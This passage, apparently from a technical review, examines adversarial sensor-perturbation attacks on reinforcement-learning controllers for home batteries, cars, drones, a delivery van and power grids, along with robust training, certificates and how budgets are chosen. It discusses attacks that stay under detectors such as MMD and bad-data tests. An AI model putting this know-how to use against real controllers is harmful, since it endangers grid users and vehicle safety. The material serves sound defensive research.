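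Random noise did no significant harm at any size tested, up to ε = 0.2. That equals 5.3 °C of temperature and 20 percentage points of battery charge, so the policy should cope well with a noisy sensor. The result is weaker evidence about a sensor that always reads 5 °C too high, because a constant error doesn't average out.

### Robots that break their safety limits

The simulated cars and drones that Fan and colleagues attacked were far more fragile. The safety cost is roughly the number of time steps on which a vehicle breaks a safety limit. The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of normal behaviour and a simulator for the same task, but no access to the policy. The perturbation budgets are in the raw units of each observation.

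| Task | Budgets | Cost with no attack | Cost at smallest budget | Cost at largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| Car, run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| Drone, circle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| Drone, run | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

Episodes in the first four tasks last up to 300 steps, so at the largest budget the car and the drone in the running tasks spent about 85% of the time in violation, meaning outside a corridor or above a speed of 1.5. If the speed reading is in metres per second, an attacker with ε = 0.20 can make a car at the limit appear to be travelling at 1.3 m/s.

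A policy that normally drives close to the limit has little room for such an error. Fan and colleagues also attacked car policies that drove more slowly, and these had no violations at budgets up to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

Unlike in CityLearn, random noise was harmful too. With ε = 0.10, it produced an average cost of 39.1 for the circling car and 128.8 for the drone in the running task. The drone's cost was about twice that of the deliberate attack at the same budget. A poor sensor might be enough to cause a failure like this without an attacker.

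Reward could be a poor measure of the damage. In MetaDrive, it stayed between 246.7 and 255.8 under attack, compared with 256.5 normally, while the policy repeatedly broke the speed limit. For the drone in the running task, the reward fell from 1,137 without an attack to 829 at the smallest budget, but it was higher at the largest budget, at 964, even though the safety cost had climbed from 8.68 to 256.14.

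Fan and colleagues' physical robot left its indoor track in 17 of 19 runs when attacked with ε = 0.1, typically after 93 of the 300 steps. It never left the track in 5 runs with random noise of the same size or in 20 runs with no attack. Two other attacks with the same access, which aimed only to change the robot's action as much as possible, succeeded in 10 of their 25 combined runs. As with the battery, the direction of the change in action mattered more than its size.

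The perturbed observations had to stay within their allowed ranges, but Fan and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could detect the perturbations or whether the readings were still consistent with one another.

Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) explicitly set this question aside in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*. They compared five algorithms on simulated robots, with black-box budgets of 25% to 200%, to measure how performance falls as perturbations grow. Results at such budgets can help rank algorithms, but they show little about attacks that have to look normal.

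### A delivery van that burned fuel it didn't need

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, studied an electric delivery van with a small engine that can recharge its battery. The policy doesn't switch the engine on directly. It adjusts an estimate of the trip's length, L, by −10, −5, 0, +5 or +10, presumably in miles. The engine starts when the battery's charge falls below

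100% × (1 − 0.9 × distance travelled / L)

with a cap of 60%. At mile 30, an estimate of 40 miles puts this threshold at 32.5%, and an estimate of 50 miles puts it at 46%. One wrong choice can therefore start the engine early, and the wrong estimate stays in place until the policy corrects it. This may be why having only five fixed actions didn't protect the van.

Wang and colleagues' attack made a van burn 2.65 litres of fuel on a recorded 40-mile trip that otherwise needed none. They list the budget as ε = 0.05 under the ℓ2 norm, but they multiply it by the square root of seven, the number of inputs, so the true limit is 0.13. If the battery's charge is scaled from 0 to 100%, the attacker could change it by 13 percentage points and leave the other inputs alone, or change all seven inputs by 5% of their ranges. The paper doesn't list the ranges of most of the other inputs, so the budget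 can't be converted into physical units for those.

On a 50-mile trip, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.02, or 2 points of charge, instead made the policy shorten its estimate when it should have lengthened it, which put the battery's 10% reserve at risk. These two trips are examples from a set of 52, and Wang and colleagues point out that the attacks didn't succeed on every trip. On average, the attacks still did much more harm than random noise of the same size.

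Wang and colleagues didn't check plausibility, and they acknowledge that their attacks ignore the links between time steps. Some of those links are strict. Distance travelled, elapsed time and fuel used can never fall during a trip. The policy itself sets the current estimate of L, so the van could check the value it receives against its last command.

### Power grids

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) attacked policies for two grid tasks. The attacker could submit readings to each policy and see its response, but didn't know its parameters.

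In the first task, the policies set the output of generators and batteries to keep voltages and power flows within limits. The budget was ε = 0.05 on normalised readings. On a simulated grid with 39 junctions, the average reward of a PPO policy fell from −2.91 to −15.44, and that of a second learned policy fell from −1.42 to −8.21. The average reward of a conventional controller, which plans ahead using an approximate model of the grid, fell only from −1.41 to −2.44. The reward combines energy losses with penalties for overloaded lines and bad voltages, so the drops in reward can't be converted into volts. But in a smaller simulated grid, a related attack made a battery charge at peak demand and overloaded a power line for more than 8 hours out of 24.

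The second task had a discrete set of actions, such as switching lines on and off. The average reward fell from 202 to 42 under attack, and the grid survived for 4.9 steps instead of 17.9. Random noise reduced the reward only to 169. (At least one published standard deviation for survival time must be wrong, since 200 runs averaging 14.4 steps can't have a standard deviation of 495.) Chen and colleagues found that the policy's scores for its top actions were very close, so a small perturbation could change their order. Confusing two closely ranked actions could disconnect the wrong line on the grid, whereas with the battery it usually changed the charging rate only slightly.

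The paper doesn't give the feature ranges needed to convert its budget into megawatts. Chen and colleagues describe the perturbations as small enough to pass the grid's checks for bad data, but they report no test of this claim. Whether the perturbations would pass probably depends on where the attacker intervenes. Changing many raw measurements separately by up to 5% would generally make them violate the grid's physical equations, and a residual test might well detect this. The test can't detect changes made after it has run, while the readings are on their way to the policy.

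## How should a budget be chosen for training and testing a controller?

The right budget depends on what the test is meant to find out. For the outdoor thermometer in the CityLearn house, five common ways of choosing a budget give limits from 0.5 °C to almost 27 °C.

| Basis | Limit for the thermometer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | 0.5 °C, if that is its rated accuracy | Does the controller work with an ordinary, imperfect sensor? |
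| Natural step changes | 0.7 °C on average, 7.6 °C at most | Would the change pass for ordinary weather? |
| What a detector misses | Between 0.8 and 1.3 °C for the MMD test on readings | How much harm can an attacker do before an alarm goes off? |
| Convention, here ε = 0.05 | 1.3 °C | Does a new method beat an older one under the same conditions? |
| What an attacker can alter | 26.6 °C, the feature's whole range | How bad could it get if someone took over this sensor? |

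Sensor error is the easiest basis to defend, because the budget comes from the sensor's data sheet. Zhang and colleagues motivate their 2020 work with the example of a car that plans its route by GPS and hits a wall because its reported position is slightly wrong. Testing with this budget means searching for the worst combination of errors within the sensor's tolerances, which is harsher than adding random noise. But an attacker has no reason to stay within those tolerances.

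Broda-Milian and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to the policy's observations. That access mostly determines which readings the attacker can change, and it doesn't limit the changes to 3% of a sensor's range. An attacker who controls only the thermometer has a budget equal to the thermometer's full range and a budget of zero on every other reading, which is very different from a small ε on every feature.

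A detector's weaknesses carry over to any budget based on it. The constrained CityLearn attack passed the MMD test on readings but failed it on step changes, so an operator who monitors step changes should test with a different set of perturbations.

Reusing budgets from earlier work makes results comparable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) say in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that they set their budgets "similarly" to those of the 2020 paper. Both papers use ε = 0.075 for Hopper, the one-legged robot, so their Hopper results can be compared. For the four-legged Ant, the budget is 0.2 in one paper and 0.15 in the other. Neither number measures how accurate a robot's joint sensors are.

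### How the budget shapes robust training

The budget matters even more in training, because it determines which false readings the policy learns to ignore. The 2020 method adds a penalty to ordinary training based on the largest change in the action that any reading in B(s), the set of allowed false readings, could cause. It estimates this change for each state the robot visits, and training reduces it.

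Protecting a policy against a larger budget makes it less responsive to real changes, and with a large enough budget it barely responds at all. Suppose a battery controller changes its charging rate by a fixed amount for every degree of outdoor temperature, and the designer wants no false reading to move the rate by more than 5% of capacity. With a budget of 0.8 °C, the policy may respond by up to 6.25% per degree, so a real warming of 10 °C can change the charging rate by 62.5% of capacity. With a budget of 4.3 °C, it may respond by only about 1.2% per degree, and the same warming changes the rate by at most 12%.

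The next table gives Hopper's average reward at ε = 0.075. The 2021 attacks include a stronger one, in which a second neural network learns by trial and error which false readings reduce the robot's reward the most.

| Policy | No attack | Strongest 2020 attack | Strongest 2021 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 636 |
| Penalty, estimated by a gradient-based search | 3,523 | 1,403 | – |
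| Penalty, calculated from outer bounds | 3,704 | 1,224 | 1,076 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 3,291 | – | 1,772 |

The 2021 paper's learned attacker cut the reward of the regularised policy that uses outer bounds from 1,224 to 1,076. Another version of the regularised policy had scored 1,403, so measuring the drop from that figure would overstate the attacker's effect. The learned attacker had a larger effect on Ant, where the ordinary policy earned 268 under the strongest earlier attack and −872 under the new one, which made the robot walk backwards.

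The policy in the last row comes from alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), in which the policy and an attacker take turns training against each other. The best version also has a memory, so it can compare a suspicious reading with earlier ones. Adding memory alone raised the reward under attack only from 636 to 784, and ATLA with memory but without the penalty reached 1,224. The reward of 1,772 has a standard deviation of 802 across episodes, so the policy still did poorly in some attacked episodes.

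Simply including attacked observations in training can backfire. In the 2020 experiments, a Hopper policy trained with attacks on half its steps earned a reward of only 174 even without an attack. A later version of this baseline learned to hop normally, with a reward of 2,755, but its reward dropped to 291 under attack.

These results are now historical, and later work has gone beyond improving the score at one fixed ε. Liang and colleagues' GRAD method trains against gradual perturbations. Nie and colleagues train their network to copy a teacher that was trained without attacks. The network's robust radius depends on the gap between its two highest action scores, and an extra term in the loss widens that gap wherever the network agrees with the teacher.

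### The CityLearn training budgets

Broda-Milian used ATLA to train the 20-action battery policy. To set the attacker's limit for each feature, Broda-Milian subtracted the feature's mean step between readings from its largest step of the year, then cut the result by about 40%. These limits were still much larger than a typical step, although the thesis describes them as based on typical variation between readings.

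| Feature | First budget | Final budget | Final budget in physical units | Final budget ÷ mean step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 0.26 | 0.16 | 4.3 °C | 6.2 |
| Relative humidity | 0.62 | 0.36 | 32 percentage points | 7.3 |
| Direct irradiance | 0.75 | 0.45 | 429 W/m² | 6.4 |
| Non-shiftable load | 0.61 | 0.37 | 2.5 kWh | 6.2 |
| Battery charge | 0.47 | 0.32 | 32 percentage points | 3.9 |
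| Electricity price | 0.90 | 0.52 | $0.17/kWh | 7.2 |
| Solar generation | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 1.3 kWh | 5.8 |
| Net electricity consumption | 0.0052 | 0.0033 | 3.0 kWh | 5.2 |

One advantage of using step changes is that CityLearn's faulty scaling of solar generation affects them as much as the readings, so the error cancels out. The solar budget of 0.0015 is about 38% of the range the panels actually cover, close to the 37% for the household load.

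The first budget was too large for the controller to learn a useful policy. After long initial training without an attacker, the policy settled on never charging or discharging the battery. False readings cannot make that policy worse, but it is no better than having no battery. Training with the reduced budget produced useful policies. When Broda-Milian halved the budget again, the attacker became too weak to lower the reward.

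This last result depends as much on the attacker as on the sensors. The black-box gradient attack with ε = 0.07 raised electricity consumption about as much as the learned attacker did with the reduced budget, even though the reduced budget is several times larger for most features. With a better attacker, a smaller budget might have been enough to train the policy, which might then have lost less of its normal performance.

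ATLA did work against the kind of attacker it trained with. A new learned attacker, not used in training, had almost no effect. ATLA also reduced the regret from every gradient-based attack. The constrained attack changed the policy's action slightly more often than before, in 44.7% of hours instead of 39.0%, but the changed actions did less harm.

Part of the explanation is that the policy relied more on the time features, which the training attacker could not alter, and less on the household load and the battery's charge. The choice of protected features therefore shaped the policy as much as the size of ε did. An attacker who could alter the time features might mislead this policy more easily than the original one.

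ATLA also made performance worse when there was no attack. For electricity consumption, this loss cancelled the gain even during the white-box attacks, and Broda-Milian and colleagues do not recommend ATLA as a general defence against such attacks in CityLearn. They think it is easier to justify at a large energy-storage facility, where a mistake could affect the grid. ATLA also gave substantial protection against the black-box attack, which may be more likely because it needs less access.

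Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If robust training worsens the normal score by 0.02 and reduces the regret by 0.05, it improves the average result only when the controller is under attack more than 40% of the time. A home battery will probably never be attacked that often. The calculation changes if one successful attack can black out a district, because an average over many hours without attacks then greatly understates the harm.

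### Limiting an attack by what the policy can still achieve

The policy that stopped using its battery had faced an attacker too strong to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by varying the strength of the training attack with the situation. In the paper's example, a robot in open ground can lose most of its sensor information and still recover, but if it loses the same information halfway across a narrow bridge, it falls however well it has trained.

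Their rule uses the value of an action, meaning the total future reward a policy can expect after taking it. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it could still achieve at least

worst-case value + α × (normal value − worst-case value)

Suppose an action has a value of 100 normally and 20 under the worst attack in the allowed set. With α = 0.6, the attacker must leave the controller able to achieve a value of at least 68. This limit may allow only a tiny perturbation on the bridge but the full budget in open ground.

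Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a large neural network, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. A standard gradient attack chooses the direction of the perturbation. A separate network predicts the reward that a slightly older copy of the policy would earn at each of 40 perturbation sizes, and the method finds the largest size that meets the rule. It then draws a size at random, usually below that limit but occasionally above it to keep the predictions accurate.

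The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 per observation and occasional attacks of up to 0.5. Policies trained at one fixed perturbation size coped well with that size but poorly with much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size uniformly at random gave broader protection. Training with α = 0.6 did better than both across the range of attacks and kept more of the normal reward. The evidence on observation attacks comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, so it's too early to say whether 0.6 is a good value elsewhere.

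The fixed-size result shows the risk of testing a policy only at its training budget. The policy may perform best at that budget and do worse under smaller perturbations that the test leaves out.

The method still needs an outer budget. If it is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, the rule preserves the original ranking of actions, and training doesn't favor a safer route. The rule also doesn't describe real attackers, who may want to make a task impossible. I would use it to choose training attacks and choose the test budget separately.

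### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof about a trained policy that covers every attack in a stated set. For a given observation, Zhang and colleagues compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole ℓ∞ ball. If the chosen action still scores highest under the worst case those bounds allow, no perturbation in the ball can change it.

With ε = 1/255, they certified every action of one policy in the video games Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. In Pong this also guarantees the score, because the game proceeds exactly as it would without an attack. The BankHeist score isn't guaranteed, because one changed action could lead to a part of the game that the certified run never visited. Another of their Pong policies had no certified actions but kept its perfect score under the attack they tried, so the lack of a certificate doesn't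 prove that a policy is weak.

For a continuous action, such as a charging rate, the certificate limits how far the action can move. It might guarantee that a false reading shifts the rate by no more than 2% of capacity. To derive a limit on lost reward from this, we would need to know how the environment responds over many steps, which is usually too complex to calculate.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly. The controller adds fresh random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every observation before the policy reads it. The attacker has a single ℓ2 budget B, which covers all the perturbations in an episode together. If the noisy policy reaches a given reward with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within B it does so with probability at least

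Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 78% for B = σ/2, 61% for B = σ and 24% for B = 2σ. More noise protects against a larger budget, but it also tends to lower p.

The proof covers attackers who watch the policy and save their budget for the most important moments. In a one-point version of Pong and in CartPole, the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended policies earned under attack. The guarantee did not scale to a full game of Pong.

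In CityLearn, the ℓ2 budget that the constrained attack can use grows with the length of the attack, from 0.14 over an hour to 0.70 over a day and 13.5 over a year. Guaranteeing even the 61% above against a day-long attack would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.70 to features that range from 0 to 1, and no battery policy would be useful with that much noise.

Both kinds of certificate are also expressed in normalised units, so converting a certified radius to a physical error depends on the normaliser's limits. Suppose a policy has a certified radius of 0.03 and the temperature limits are 26.6 °C apart, so the certificate covers an error of 0.8 °C. An engineer widens the limits to 60 °C and adjusts the network's first layer so that the policy responds to real temperatures exactly as before. The controller is as robust as it was, but the certified radius for temperature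 alone is now 0.013. If the engineer instead leaves the network unchanged, a radius of 0.03 corresponds to 1.8 °C, but only because the policy now responds less to real changes in temperature, and it may control the battery badly as a result.

With policy smoothing, the normaliser also sets the size of the added noise. In CityLearn, σ = 0.1 means 2.7 °C of noise on the temperature and 88 kWh on the solar output, which would make the solar reading useless. Correcting the solar upper limit to 3.5 kWh would reduce the solar noise to 0.35 kWh, and the same budget B would then cover a much smaller physical error.

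### Worst-case or realistic budgets?

One reason to test a controller without plausibility limits is that the limits may be wrong. A rule learned from last year's weather can exclude a reading that an attacker could send and the controller would accept. Another reason is that an attacker who needs only one hour of bad charging may not care whether somebody notices the next day. Broda-Milian and colleagues use their strongest attacks to show designers how risky it is to deploy a vulnerable policy.

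The argument against allowing physically impossible readings is that they can dominate the result. A team could spend months making a battery policy robust to 26 kWh of false solar output when one line of code would reject it. Training on such readings is worse than testing on them, because it may make the policy respond less to genuine changes in daily operation.

I think a security test should assume a physical limit only if something in the deployed system enforces it. For example, the test can leave out negative sunlight readings if the controller rejects them, but it should include them if the controller accepts any input, even though they are physically impossible. The same applies to relations between sensors and to limits on how quickly a reading may change. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may respect these limits even when nothing enforces them, and results for that case should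 be reported separately.

The term "worst-case" can also be misleading when the budget is small. A thermometer stuck 5 °C too high is realistic, but a worst-case search with a budget of 0.8 °C will never find it because the error is far outside that budget.

For most controllers, I would first set the training budget to the sensors' tolerances, in physical units, and enlarge it only while normal performance remains acceptable. I would then test at several budgets, once with only the limits the controller enforces and once with the extra limits an attacker would have to respect to stay hidden. The difference between the two results shows how much of the apparent safety depends on someone monitoring the data.

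### What an evaluation should report

A reader needs the following information to judge what a budget allowed:

- the scaler, including its limits or standard deviations, whether they stayed fixed during the test, and whether clipping came before or after the attack
- each feature's budget in physical units, along with the norm and any total budget for the episode
- the ratio of each budget to the feature's natural step change, preferably by hour or season for features such as sunlight
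- the plausibility constraints, including protected features, and which of them the deployed controller enforces
- the detector, the data it used, its false-alarm rate and the share of attacks it caught.

For the thermometer in the constrained CityLearn attack, the entry would list min-max limits 26.6 °C apart and a budget of ±0.8 °C, which is 1.15 times the mean hourly step. It would also record that the attack kept each reading within the recorded range but did not limit changes between hours. Under detection, it would include the MMD test on a full year of data, with separate results for the readings and their step changes.
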